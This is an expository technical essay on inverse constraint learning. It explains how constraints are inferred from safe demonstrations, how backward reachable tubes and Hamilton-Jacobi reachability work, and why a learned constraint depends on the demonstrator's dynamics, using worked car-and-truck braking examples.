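# Why Constraints Inferred from Safe Demonstrations Depend on the Demonstrator's Dynamics

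## Inferring constraints from safe demonstrations

Inverse constraint learning (ICL) is the problem of inferring, from records of safe behaviour, what constraint a person or machine was obeying. For example, a driver might cross a forest many times from different starting points, trying to reach the far side quickly and never hitting a tree. A learning program is given the tracks of all her drives and her goal of saving time, but no map of the trees and no rule against hitting them. From this, it tries to infer where a car must not go.

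The ground under her tracks is safe, at least for a car moving as hers did. A blank patch may hold a trunk, or she may just have had no reason to go there. Knowing her goal helps tell these cases apart. If a blank patch lies across a shortcut, and she lost time on every crossing by steering around it, it probably held something worth avoiding. A blank patch far behind all her starting points gives no such evidence.

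In machine learning and control, the *state* is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next. For a car, this is roughly its position, heading and speed. At each moment the agent, here the driver, picks an *action*, such as braking or turning the wheel. The *dynamics* are the rule that determines the next state from the present state, the action and any outside disturbance, such as a gust of wind. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions in each state. A *reward* function scores states and actions by how much they help with the task. A *constraint* function also scores states and actions, but to mark those the agent must avoid regardless of reward. A *demonstration* is one recorded run of an expert's policy.

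One piece of notation covers both kinds of score. For a policy $\pi$ and any scoring function $f$,

$$J(\pi, f) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} f(s_t, a_t)\Big],$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at time $t$, $T$ is the length of the run, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over runs of $\pi$. With the reward $r$ in place of $f$, this is the total reward the policy can expect. With a constraint $c$, it is the total violation. Reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by trial and error, looks for the policy with the largest $J(\pi, r)$. Constrained reinforcement learning looks for the largest $J(\pi, r)$ among policies with $J(\pi, c) \le \delta$, where $\delta$ is a tolerance. If $c$ never goes below zero and $\delta$ is zero, the policy may never touch a forbidden state at all.

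ICL is the inverse of constrained reinforcement learning. The learner knows the reward, sees the expert's demonstrations, and infers the constraint $c$. Much of the literature calls this problem inverse constrained reinforcement learning.

### What the expert passed up

Constraints can be inferred from safe demonstrations because they forbid rewarding behaviour that the expert could have chosen but did not. In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) compare the expert with a policy that pursues reward without any constraint, and infer that whatever this policy does and the expert does not do is probably forbidden.

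Suppose the straight line through the forest takes 10 seconds and runs into a trunk, while the driver's route takes 13. The learner first trains a policy with no constraint, which drives the straight line. The driver never used the middle stretch of that line, though it would have saved her three seconds, so the learner marks the stretch as forbidden and trains again. The new policy might pass just beside the forbidden stretch and take 11 seconds. She did not take that route either, so the learner forbids a little more. This repeats until the fastest permitted route takes 13 seconds and looks like hers. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu et al., 2025) illustrates the same process in a grid world, where each round adds a newly inferred region to the forbidden area until the learner's path matches the expert's.

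Newer methods use the same idea even when they drop the rounds of trial and error. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) fits a model of the dynamics to the safe demonstrations alone, then uses it to generate imagined runs that are close to the demonstrated ones but would have earned more reward. These runs serve as examples of what the constraint rules out, and no vehicle has to perform them.

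Inferring constraints depends on knowing the reward. A driver who loves scenery and one who fears trees may take the same route, and Liu and colleagues explain that the field usually treats the reward as given because too many pairs of reward and constraint fit the same demonstrations. Even with a known reward, several constraints can fit, and their survey shows an expert path on a small grid that three different forbidden regions explain equally well. A common tie-breaker is to prefer the smallest region that accounts for the detour. Kim and colleagues note that if two candidate constraints differ only on states the expert never visits, the demonstrations give no reason to choose between them.

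### The multi-task game

Kim and colleagues turned the alternation into a zero-sum game between a policy player, which picks policies, and a constraint player, which picks a constraint $c$ from a class $\mathcal{F}_c$, such as the functions that a neural network of a certain size can represent. Their multi-task version has $K$ tasks. Task $k$ has its own reward $r^k$ (reach the bridge, reach the lodge) and its own expert policy $\pi_E^k$, which the learner knows only through demonstrations. Kim and colleagues assume that all tasks share the same dynamics and safety constraint.

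In the inner step the constraint stays fixed and the policy player does the best it can under it. For each task the algorithm solves

$$\pi^k = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi} \; J(\pi, r^k) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J(\pi, c) \le 0,$$

where $\Pi$ is the set of policies on offer and $\pi^k$ is the learner's policy for task $k$. The algorithm does this by training on a penalised reward, $r^k - \lambda^k c$. The multiplier $\lambda^k$ sets the price of a violation. The algorithm raises it when the policy breaks the constraint too much and lowers it when there is room to spare.

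In the outer step the policies stay fixed and the constraint player picks the constraint that best separates them from the experts:

$$c \leftarrow \arg\max_{c \in \tilde{\mathcal{F}}_c} \; \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big[\, J(\pi^k, c) - J(\pi_E^k, c) \,\big].$$

The first term grows when $c$ is high on states where the learner's policies spend time. The second term is subtracted, so it lowers the objective when $c$ is high where the experts spend time. The chosen constraint is therefore high where learners go and experts do not. The set $\tilde{\mathcal{F}}_c$ contains only those constraints in $\mathcal{F}_c$ under which every expert scores zero or less, which excludes any candidate that would mark the demonstrations as unsafe. The full algorithm also sums over the policies from all earlier rounds and subtracts a regularising term to keep the constraint from changing sharply between rounds. Yang and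 Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, describe the outer step as training a classifier to separate the states the learner visits from the states the expert visits.

Written as a single objective, the game is

$$\max_{c \in \mathcal{F}_c} \; \min_{\pi^{1:K} \in \Pi} \; \max_{\lambda^{1:K} > 0} \; \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big[\, J(\pi_E^k, r^k - \lambda^k c) - J(\pi^k, r^k - \lambda^k c) \,\big].$$

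Each bracket is the expert's penalised reward minus the learner's. The policy player tries to shrink this gap, and the constraint player tries to widen it.

Several tasks are needed for coverage, meaning how much of the safe territory the demonstrations visit. Practitioners commonly add an entropy bonus to the reward, which encourages the policy to vary its choices. With this bonus and a rich enough class of policies, the learner gives some probability to every state it can reach. The constraint player then gains by forbidding every state the expert skipped, safe or not. If the forest driver only ever went from one lodge to one bridge, the learner could end up with a constraint that permits a single road. Drives between many lodges and many bridges cover most of the safe ground, so the constraint wrongly forbids less of it.

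Kim and colleagues tested this with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze whose walls it could walk through for a penalty. The experts avoided the walls, and the learner had to infer the walls' locations. With demonstrations toward only one goal, the inferred constraint contained spurious walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. In the published grid, 15 of the 64 open cells are marked as walls, including seven of the ten goal cells. Learning a separate constraint for each of the ten goals and taking their average or maximum did not correct the map either. A single constraint learned from all ten tasks together matches the true walls in every cell after its output is thresholded to zeros and ones.

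The maze result is encouraging about constraint recovery, but the method's theoretical guarantee is narrower. For the single-task game, Kim and colleagues proved that at least one of the constraints the algorithm produces leads to a policy that earns at least as much reward as the expert and violates the true constraint only slightly more than the expert does, with the excess shrinking over successive rounds. This doesn't establish which states the inferred constraint forbids. Their analysis requires as many distinct expert policies as there are state-action pairs to identify the true constraint everywhere, and none of those policies may be a mixture of the others. They call constraint recovery a "red herring" on realistic problems. They did recover true constraints in experiments that limited the candidates to a very simple family. When the constraint had to be a linear function of the robot's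 velocity, the algorithm converged on the true speed limit of 0.75.

### Reasons to want the constraint rather than the behaviour

Behaviour cloning uses demonstrations more directly, by training a policy to output the action the expert took in each state. Liu and colleagues name two weaknesses. First, a small prediction error moves the policy into a state slightly off the expert's track, where it has fewer examples to rely on and errs again, so mistakes accumulate over a run. Second, the policy is hard to transfer to an environment with different dynamics, since the right steering angle for one car on dry ground is wrong for another on mud.

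A copied policy is also tied to its task, so a program that clones the forest driver learns only to go where she went. But an engineer can combine a constraint with a new reward. Kim and colleagues give the example of a household robot, which should not break the plates whether its owner asks it to make toast or to wash up. Nobody thinks to write this rule down because a human helper would take it for granted. If the robot can learn it from people doing various chores, it can also follow it in a chore that no one demonstrated.

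People also hope to reuse constraints in other environments. *ILCL* (2025), a method for learning constraints on the order of events, transfers its learned constraints to new, randomly generated environments and trains a new policy in each. Liu and colleagues write that inferred constraints can "effectively generalize across multiple environments". The most ambitious hope is to reuse constraints across agents, for example by learning them from a human driving a small car, for which the forest is dangerous, and applying them to a lorry or a tracked robot.

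How well an inferred constraint transfers to a different vehicle depends on what the constraint describes. If it describes the positions of trees, which don't change with the vehicle, a lorry's planner can use it unchanged and calculate how early the lorry must brake.

### What ICL returns

*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy, Francis, Kaess and Bajcsy, 2025) shows, in theory and in simulation, that inverse constraint learning (ICL) usually recovers all the states from which failure is inevitable, not just the states where failure has already happened. Control theorists call this larger set the backward reachable tube (BRT) of the failure set. For example, a car heading straight for a tree trunk at high speed from three metres away has not crashed yet, but no braking or steering can prevent the crash. A careful driver is never in that state, so the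 inferred constraint forbids it along with the collision itself. Excluding these states leaves fewer policies to search through, so training a safe policy on the same system should take fewer samples. However, which states make failure inevitable depends on how hard the car can brake and turn, so a constraint learned from one vehicle depends on that vehicle's dynamics and may be wrong for another.

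The authors first posted the paper in January 2025 and revised it in August 2025. The Reinforcement Learning Journal (RLJ, 2025) lists it among the papers from that month's Reinforcement Learning Conference, and the US National Science Foundation's public record names the conference as publisher.

Yang and Sibai, at Washington University in St. Louis, have since built on this result. They label simulated states as safe or unsafe with an inferred constraint, then use the labels to train a function that lets a safety filter correct a controller's actions. They take the finding as a premise and say it requires an ideal ICL algorithm and an expert that either behaves with maximum entropy, spreading its choices as widely as safety allows, or supplies demonstrations from several tasks that share the constraint. They caution that if an expert falls short of this by avoiding some safe states for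 reasons unrelated to safety, and the learner's policy visits those states, ICL will count them as forbidden too, and the inferred constraint will be larger than the BRT.

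## Failure sets and the states from which failure is unavoidable

The *failure set*, written $\mathcal{F}$, contains the states in which failure has already happened. For a car, a map and the car's outline are enough to tell whether a state is in $\mathcal{F}$. The backward reachable tube (BRT), which contains the states from which failure is unavoidable, also depends on how well the car brakes, so its definition must include the dynamics.

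Write the dynamics as $\dot{s} = f(s, a, w)$, where $\dot{s}$ is the rate at which the state changes, $a$ is the agent's action and $w$ is the disturbance. Both $a$ and $w$ have limits. The agent picks $a$ by a policy $\pi$, and the disturbance follows some rule $\mu$. Let $\xi_{s_0}^{\pi,\mu}(t)$ be the state at time $t$ in a run that starts from $s_0$ under $\pi$ and $\mu$. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* defines the *safe set* as

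$$S^{\text{safe}} = \{\, s_0 : \exists \pi \;\; \forall \mu \;\; \forall t \ge 0, \;\; \xi_{s_0}^{\pi,\mu}(t) \notin \mathcal{F} \,\}.$$

A state is safe if some policy keeps the system out of the failure set for all future time, under every disturbance within the limits. A state can therefore be safe even if a reckless driver might crash from it, as long as a good driver could avoid crashing. A car that will be fine for the next ten seconds but can't avoid hitting a wall after that is not in a safe state.

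The BRT is the complement of the safe set. Negating the definition flips each quantifier:

$$\text{BRT}(\mathcal{F}) = \{\, s_0 : \forall \pi \;\; \exists \mu \;\; \exists t \ge 0, \;\; \xi_{s_0}^{\pi,\mu}(t) \in \mathcal{F} \,\}.$$

If there is no disturbance, the agent will fail from these states whatever it does. With a disturbance, no policy can guarantee that the agent avoids failure. A driver inside the BRT may still avoid failure on a calm day, because the BRT is defined for the worst wind that the limits allow.

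Both ideas have older names. In the mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin's viability theory, the safe set is the *viability kernel* of the states outside $\mathcal{F}$. The roboticists Thierry Fraichard and Hajime Asama introduced the term *inevitable collision states* for states from which a robot will collide whatever it does. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) uses their term for states outside the safe set that are not yet collisions. The BRT consists of these states and the failure set.

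### A car and a truck in front of a wall

Derajić illustrates the difference with a robot driving along a line toward a wall, which can be solved by hand. Suppose the robot is at distance $d$ from the wall, approaches it at speed $v$, and can brake at up to $b$ metres per second squared. Its state is the pair $(d, v)$, and the failure set consists of all states with $d \le 0$.

Under full braking the speed falls by $b$ every second, so the vehicle stops after $v/b$ seconds. In that time it covers

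$$v \cdot \frac{v}{b} - \frac{1}{2}\, b \left(\frac{v}{b}\right)^2 = \frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

No other action stops the vehicle in a shorter distance. The BRT is therefore the failure set plus all states with $v > 0$ and $d \le v^2/(2b)$, from which the vehicle cannot avoid the wall. A vehicle on the boundary stops just as its bumper touches the wall. Touching counts as failure here, so the boundary belongs to the BRT. Derajić counts this case as safe, which removes only the boundary from the BRT.

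At 20 m/s (72 km/h), a car with $b = 8$ m/s² needs 25 m to stop, and a truck with $b = 4$ m/s² needs 50 m. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so at 40 m/s they need 100 m and 200 m.

If both vehicles are 30 m from the wall and approaching it at 20 m/s, the car can stop with 5 m to spare, but the truck hits the wall at about 12.6 m/s even when braking as hard as it can. This state is therefore in the truck's BRT but not in the car's, even though the wall, and so the failure set, is the same for both.

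A collision check that looks only at the current distance would pass the truck, since it is still 30 m clear of the wall.

### Tubes and sets

In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017) define a *backward reachable set* as the states from which the system is in the target at exactly the end of a fixed period. They define a *backward reachable tube* as the states from which it enters the target at any time during the period. Some papers use "backward reachable set" to mean the tube.

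Suppose a rope hangs across the road and the car is one metre from it, approaching at 20 m/s. Even under full braking, the car stops 24 m beyond the rope. It will not be touching the rope five seconds from now, so its present state is outside the five-second reachable set. But it hits the rope almost at once, so the state is inside the five-second tube. A safety analysis needs the tube because a crash matters whenever it happens.

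The length of the period is the *horizon*, $T$. The BRT defined above has an infinite horizon, and "BRT" means the infinite-horizon tube unless a horizon is given.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

The BRT can be derived by hand for only a few systems. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes it numerically from the failure set, the dynamics, and the limits on actions and disturbances.

It begins by replacing the failure set with a function. The *signed distance* $h(s)$ is the distance from the state $s$ to the edge of the failure set, positive outside the set and negative inside. For a round trunk of radius 0.5 m, a point 3 m from the centre has signed distance 2.5 m, and the centre has −0.5 m. The failure set is the set of states with $h(s) \le 0$.

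Next, the method scores a whole run by the smallest signed distance it reaches, $\min_{t \in [0,T]} h(\xi(t))$. If the score is zero or less, the run touched the failure set. Because the score measures how close the car comes to crashing, not just whether it crashes, it can be analyzed with calculus.

The agent and the disturbance then play a game in which the agent tries to maximize this score and the disturbance tries to minimize it. Bansal and colleagues give the example of two aircraft that must stay five miles apart, where one pilot's controls are the action and the other aircraft's controls are the disturbance. The first pilot can then keep that distance from any state in the safe set, whatever the second aircraft does within its limits.

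The outcome depends on the information available to each player. In the standard formulation, the disturbance can depend on the agent's action at the same instant but not on later actions. Formally, if two action sequences agree up to some moment, the disturbance's responses to them must also agree up to that moment. Real wind does not respond to steering, but Bansal and colleagues explain that for any action the agent takes, some possible wind is the worst one, and the formulation guards against that wind.

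The score under best play from both sides is the *value function*, $V(s, T)$. If the horizon is zero, no time passes and $V(s, 0) = h(s)$. For longer horizons, $V$ solves an equation built from the *Hamiltonian*

$$H(s, \nabla V) = \max_{a} \min_{w} \; \nabla V(s,T) \cdot f(s, a, w).$$

The gradient $\nabla V$ gives the change in $V$ for a small change in each part of the state. Its product with the velocity $f$ is the rate at which $V$ changes as the system moves. $H$ is therefore the best rate the agent can secure against the worst disturbance. The value function satisfies

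$$\min \Big\{ \, h(s) - V(s,T), \;\; H(s, \nabla V) - \frac{\partial V}{\partial T} \, \Big\} = 0.$$

This is the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs *variational inequality*. Both terms must be at least zero, and at least one must equal zero. When the first term is zero, $V = h$, and the closest approach to failure is now. Otherwise the closest approach lies in the future, and the second term must be zero, so lengthening the horizon changes the value at the rate $H$. Most papers count time backwards from zero, which flips the sign in front of the time derivative.

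The braking example gives a way to check this. The dynamics are $\dot{d} = -v$ and $\dot{v} = -a$, where $a$ is the braking and is at most $b$. While the vehicle is still moving at the end of the horizon ($T \le v/b$), its closest approach under full braking is

$$V = d - \left( vT - \tfrac{1}{2} b T^2 \right).$$

The partial derivatives of this function are 1 with respect to $d$ and $-T$ with respect to $v$, so $H = \max_a (-v + aT) = -v + bT$, with the maximum at full braking. The derivative of $V$ with respect to $T$ is also $-v + bT$, so the second term is zero. The first term is the distance covered, $vT - \tfrac{1}{2}bT^2$, which is never negative. For horizons longer than the stopping time, $V$ stays at $d - v^2/(2b)$, which is zero or less exactly when the vehicle cannot stop in time.

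The difference $h - V$ is the braking distance, $v^2/(2b)$, which depends on the speed and the brakes but not on the wall's position. Derajić uses this split to build learned safety functions. The program measures the distance to obstacles directly, and a neural network learns only the amount to subtract for the dynamics. Since this amount can't be negative, the network's errors can't make the program treat the inside of a known obstacle as safe.

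The last step is to identify the BRT as the set of states with $V \le 0$. There has been some confusion about whether states with $V = 0$ belong to it, and *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues, 2026) corrected the theorems involved. It proved that the BRT is the set with $V \le 0$, and the safe set is the set with $V > 0$, under two conditions that earlier work often overlooked. First, the failure set must include its boundary, so a trajectory that only touches the boundary still counts as a failure. Second, for each state and action, the velocities that the disturbance can produce must form a convex set, meaning that if it can produce two velocities, it can also produce every weighted average of them.

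Hirsch and colleagues show why convexity matters with a point that rises at a steady speed toward a single forbidden spot. The agent can push the point left or right at any speed up to 1, while the disturbance always pushes left or right at full strength. By switching quickly between the two directions, the disturbance can bring the point arbitrarily close to the spot, so the value function is zero at the starting state and puts it on the edge of the BRT. But the agent can always escape. It waits until the disturbance has moved the point slightly to one side, then pushes the same way at full strength, and the disturbance can at most cancel that push. They say that practitioners need not worry much about such cases. Convexity holds automatically when the disturbance adds to the velocity and can take any value in an interval, as it does for the simulated vehicle in *Your Learned Constraint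 is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*.

The value function also determines the best evasive action, which is the one that attains the maximum in $H$. A safety filter can leave the controller's actions unchanged while $V$ is well above zero and apply the evasive action when $V$ gets close to zero.

### Solving it on a grid

The standard solver, described by Derajić, stores one value of $V$ at each point of a grid over the state space. It first sets every value to $h$. In each round, it estimates the gradient at each point from neighbouring values, finds the best action and worst disturbance there, and adds a small time step multiplied by $H$ to the stored value. It then lowers any value above $h$ to $h$. Each round lengthens the horizon by one time step. When the values stop changing, the solver has reached the infinite-horizon solution.

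The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 points per variable, three variables need a million values and six need a trillion, which take four terabytes at four bytes each. Derajić puts the practical limit at about five or six state variables, with computing times of seconds to minutes.

Better hardware and code have made small problems much faster to solve. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, solved a standard pursuit problem with three state variables in 9 milliseconds on one workstation graphics card. A problem with four variables and 31 grid points per variable took 16 milliseconds. They argue that robots should recompute the BRT while they move, because a BRT computed in advance loses its guarantee when the wind, the obstacles or the robot's dynamics change. Recomputing the BRT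 still requires knowing the failure set, and the computation required still grows exponentially with the number of variables.

Neural networks can replace the grid on larger problems, but their solutions are approximate. *Reachability Barrier Networks* (Kim, Sharpless and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to satisfy the variational inequality at sampled states. On a car with three state variables, where the grid solution could still be computed, the intersection of the two sets was about 97% of their union. The paper then applies the method to three cars avoiding one another, a problem with nine variables and no grid solution to check against. In simulated runs with a safety filter, the network's classification of the starting state as safe or unsafe matched the outcome between 97.8% and 99.2% of the time. A small error near $V = 0$ can still make an unsafe state appear safe, so the paper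 also presents a version that shrinks the safe set until it meets a chosen probability of safety. In the same test, that version never wrongly classified a starting state as safe, but it wrongly rejected between 6.8% and 16% of the starting states.

### What makes the BRT grow

**Weaker control.** Suppose one vehicle can take every action that another can, and some more. Any policy that keeps the weaker vehicle safe is also available to the stronger one, so every state that is safe for the weaker vehicle is safe for the stronger. The weaker vehicle therefore has the larger BRT. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* orders three vehicles this way, with $M_>$ the most agile, $M$ moderately agile and $M_<$ the least:

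$$\mathcal{F} \equiv \text{BRT}_{M_>} \subset \text{BRT}_{M} \subset \text{BRT}_{M_<}.$$

The equality on the left is an idealisation that assumes $M_>$ can stop or turn away instantly. In the wall example, the BRT shrinks toward the failure set as $b$ grows, but it is larger than the failure set for any finite $b$.

The ordering depends on one vehicle being able to do everything the other can. If a van brakes harder than a motorbike but steers more slowly, neither can do everything the other can. In front of a tree, some states are safe only for the van and others only for the motorbike, so neither BRT contains the other.

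**Stronger disturbance.** The safe set requires one policy to work against every disturbance, so allowing more disturbances can only remove states from it. Suppose the road slopes down toward the wall by an unknown amount, which can pull a vehicle forward at up to 2 m/s². In the worst case, the car's braking falls from 8 to 6 m/s² and the truck's from 4 to 2 m/s². At 20 m/s, the car now needs 33 m to stop instead of 25 m, and the truck needs 100 m instead of 50 m. The same disturbance cancels a larger share of the truck's braking. If the pull could exceed 4 m/s², the truck could not hold its position, and its BRT would cover the whole road.

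A run that fails within three seconds also fails within four, so lengthening the horizon never shrinks the tube or raises the value of a fixed state. The table shows both vehicles starting 45 m away at 20 m/s, without the slope.

| Horizon (s) | Value for the car (m) | Value for the truck (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 45 |
| 1 | 29 | 27 |
| 2 | 21 | 13 |
| 3 | 20 | 3 |
| 4 | 20 | −3 |
| 5 or more | 20 | −5 |

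The car stops after 2.5 seconds, 20 m short of the wall, and its value stays at 20 m. The truck's value becomes negative after about 3.4 seconds, when it hits the wall. Someone who looked only three seconds ahead would call the truck's state safe, although the crash is already certain. For a fixed obstacle, the tube normally stops changing once the horizon is long enough, which here is five seconds for a truck at this speed. Derajić notes that the tube may never stop changing if obstacles keep moving.

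### The operator $g$

So far the failure set has been the starting point, but the computation accepts any set of states to avoid, including one that an algorithm has inferred. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* therefore defines an operator $g$, which takes any forbidden set $C$ and returns its BRT under given dynamics:

$$g(C) = \{\, s_0 : \forall \pi \;\; \exists \mu \;\; \exists t \ge 0, \;\; \xi_{s_0}^{\pi,\mu}(t) \in C \,\}.$$

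A subscript on $g$ identifies the dynamics when there is more than one system, as in $g_{\text{car}}$ and $g_{\text{truck}}$. The BRT of the failure set is $g(\mathcal{F})$. Three properties of $g$ follow directly from the definition if the dynamics do not change over time.

**$g(C)$ contains $C$.** A run that starts in $C$ is in $C$ at $t = 0$, whatever the policy.

**$g$ preserves inclusion.** Suppose $C \subseteq D$ and take a state in $g(C)$. For every policy, some disturbance drives the system from that state into $C$, and therefore into $D$, so the state is also in $g(D)$. Hence $g(C) \subseteq g(D)$, and forbidding more states never makes the BRT smaller.

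**Applying $g$ twice gives the same set as applying it once, so $g(g(C)) = g(C)$.** Any set lies inside its own BRT, so $g(g(C))$ contains $g(C)$. For the other direction, from any state outside $g(C)$, some policy $\pi$ keeps the system out of $C$ forever, against every disturbance. Suppose that under $\pi$ some disturbance could bring the system to a state $s'$ in $g(C)$. By the definition of $g(C)$, no policy can guarantee avoiding $C$ from $s'$, so if the agent continues with $\pi$, some disturbance will drive the system into $C$. Following the first disturbance until $s'$ and the second one afterward would therefore drive the system from the original state into $C$ under $\pi$, which contradicts the choice of $\pi$. So $\pi$ also keeps the system out of $g(C)$, and the original state is outside $g(g(C))$.

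For example, a car travelling at 20 m/s and 26 m from the wall is one metre outside its BRT. If it brakes fully, it covers 18.75 m while slowing to 10 m/s, which leaves 7.25 m. It needs 6.25 m to stop from that speed, so it is still one metre outside. Derajić states the same fact in terms of the safe set, which is the largest region outside the failure set that some control can keep the system inside.

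This requires an infinite horizon. With a horizon of one second, the truck's tube at 20 m/s reaches 18 m from the wall. If that tube is then treated as the forbidden set, its own one-second tube reaches 32 m, the same as a two-second tube of the wall. The dynamics must also be the same both times, so $g_{\text{truck}}$ may change the car's BRT.

An operator with these three properties is a closure operator. If a set $C$ lies between the failure set and its BRT, so that $\mathcal{F} \subseteq C \subseteq g(\mathcal{F})$, then applying $g$ throughout gives $g(\mathcal{F}) \subseteq g(C) \subseteq g(g(\mathcal{F})) = g(\mathcal{F})$. Every such $C$ therefore has the same BRT as the failure set and, under the same dynamics, leaves the same states safe.

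## Why safe demonstrations cannot tell the two sets apart

The forest driver never hits a tree, so she never enters a state from which hitting one is unavoidable. Suppose another driver has the same car and the same goals, but her instructions forbid all such states (the BRT), not just the trees. She would drive the same way, so someone who sees only the drives can't work out which instructions the driver had. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* proves this equivalence as Lemma 4.1, and its main theorem depends on it.

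### The lemma and its proof

Let $P(\pi)$ be any measure of how well a policy does its task, such as its total reward. Let $\mathbb{1}[s \in C]$ equal 1 when the state $s$ is in the set $C$ and 0 otherwise. Then $J(\pi, \mathbb{1}[\cdot \in C])$ is the expected time that $\pi$ spends in $C$, and requiring it to be zero forbids $C$ altogether. An expert who avoids only the failure set $\mathcal{F}$ solves

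$$\pi_a^\star = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi} P(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J(\pi, \mathbb{1}[\cdot \in \mathcal{F}]) = 0,$$

and an expert who avoids the whole tube solves

$$\pi_b^\star = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi} P(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J(\pi, \mathbb{1}[\cdot \in \text{BRT}(\mathcal{F})]) = 0.$$

The lemma is that both problems have the same set of solutions, $\pi_a^\star = \pi_b^\star$.

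A policy that stays out of the BRT also stays out of the failure set, because the failure set lies inside its BRT.

Conversely, a policy that stays out of the failure set also stays out of the BRT. If one of its runs entered the BRT at a state $s$, every policy from $s$ would lead to failure, including the expert's own, so the run would enter the failure set.

The two experts thus choose from the same policies and score them with the same $P$, so they have the same optimal policies. The published proof applies the second argument only to optimal policies, but the argument does not require optimality.

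In continuous time, $J$ is an integral, so touching the failure set for a single instant adds nothing to it. The lemma needs the stricter reading, in which the run never touches the set.

Researchers who design safe controllers already use this equivalence to replace one rule with the other. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) explains that a controller that only avoids the failure set at each step may reach a state that has not failed but from which failure can't be avoided. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) replaces "never enter the failure set" with "never leave the viability kernel", its name for the safe set, and notes that this doesn't change which policies count as safe. The second rule helps a designer because it gives earlier warning, but because both rules allow the same policies, an observer can't tell from safe behavior which one the expert had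 in mind.

The lemma holds for every $P$, so no choice of reward can separate the two sets. Even if an observer recorded the driver on a thousand tasks, each drive would be optimal under both rules. More tasks improve coverage, but only up to the edge of the BRT, since a safe drive can't pass through a state from which she would crash.

### Other constraints that fit the same behaviour

The lemma covers only two sets, but the same result holds for any two forbidden sets with the same BRT. The operator $g$ takes a forbidden set to its BRT. The argument about entering the BRT works for any forbidden set $C$, so a policy stays out of $C$ forever, against every disturbance, exactly when it stays out of $g(C)$. If $g(C) = g(D)$, the policies that stay out of $C$ are the same ones that stay out of $D$, so the two constraints permit the same behaviour.

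Conversely, if $g(C)$ and $g(D)$ differ, some state belongs to only one of them, say $g(D)$. From that state, some policy can avoid $C$ forever, but no policy can guarantee avoiding $D$, so an expert could start a run there under $C$ but not under $D$. Two constraints therefore permit the same behaviour from every starting state exactly when their BRTs are equal. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* doesn't state this generalisation, which follows from the definition of $g$.

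In particular, all the sets between the failure set and its BRT fit the same demonstrations, because they share that BRT. The car that brakes at 8 m/s² shows how different they can be. Suppose it starts 61 m from the wall at its top speed of 20 m/s, and the driver wants to cross a line one metre from the wall as soon as possible, without ever hitting the wall. Here are three rules she might be following:

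- She must not touch the wall ($d \le 0$).
- She must not touch the wall or be in any state from which the car would hit it at more than 10 m/s even under full braking ($v^2 - 16d > 100$). At 20 m/s, this rules out distances below 18.75 m.
- She must not be in the BRT. At 20 m/s, this rules out distances of 25 m or less.

The best drive is the same under each rule. The driver holds 20 m/s until she is just over 25 m from the wall, then brakes fully and crosses the line at just under 4 m/s, about 3.8 seconds from the start. Without any rule, she would cross it after 3 seconds. The first rule does not forbid being 20 m from the wall at 20 m/s, but a driver who obeys it is never there, because from that point she could not avoid breaking it.

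A constraint can leave out part of the failure set. Suppose a learner forbids only the outer 10 cm of a tree trunk and marks the middle as safe. A vehicle that moves continuously can't reach the middle without crossing the outer layer, so any drive that starts outside the trunk is safe under this constraint exactly when it is safe with the whole trunk forbidden. Whether the two constraints have the same BRT depends on the vehicle. A tiny robot placed in the middle could stay there forever, so the middle is safe if only the outer layer is forbidden, but no demonstration that starts outside can reveal that. An aeroplane can't stop, so if it starts inside a ring-shaped no-fly zone whose hole is narrower than its tightest turning circle, it must eventually cross the ring. For the aeroplane, the ring and the solid disc therefore have the same BRT.

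The forbidden set in the wall example can also be hollow. Suppose a rule forbids only the states in which the car is between 0 and 1 m short of the distance it needs to stop. At 20 m/s, this is the strip between 24 and 25 m from the wall, so the rule permits hitting the wall at 20 m/s. But when a driver brakes too late, her shortfall grows continuously from zero, so she must pass through the strip before she can crash. For drives that start outside the BRT, this rule therefore permits the same drives as a rule against touching the wall.

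A hollow set keeps a vehicle out only if the vehicle can't jump over its outer layer. Many learning programs treat time as a series of steps, and a car at 20 m/s moves 2 m in a tenth of a second, so two consecutive recorded positions could lie on opposite sides of a tree trunk. In the experiments in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018), the straight lines between some demonstrated positions cut through the forbidden region, because only the positions themselves had to stay out of it. With discrete time, the outer layer has to be thicker than the distance the vehicle travels in one step.

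Chou and colleagues also proved a limit on how much of an unsafe set an observer can identify for certain. Their method generates runs that have a lower cost than the expert's and obey the known dynamics, so each must break the unknown constraint somewhere. The observer can be sure that a particular state is unsafe only if other demonstrations show that every other state in the run is safe. The states just before and just after it are then safe, so it lies within one step of the edge of the unsafe set. As the steps get shorter, the part of the unsafe set that the observer can identify shrinks to the boundary.

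For the same reason, an observer can't separate the wall from the rest of the BRT. A car that hits the wall at 20 m/s has crossed at least 25 m that no safe driver has crossed at that speed. The observer can conclude that the run contains a forbidden state, but no demonstration shows that the states in that stretch are allowed, so any of them could be forbidden.

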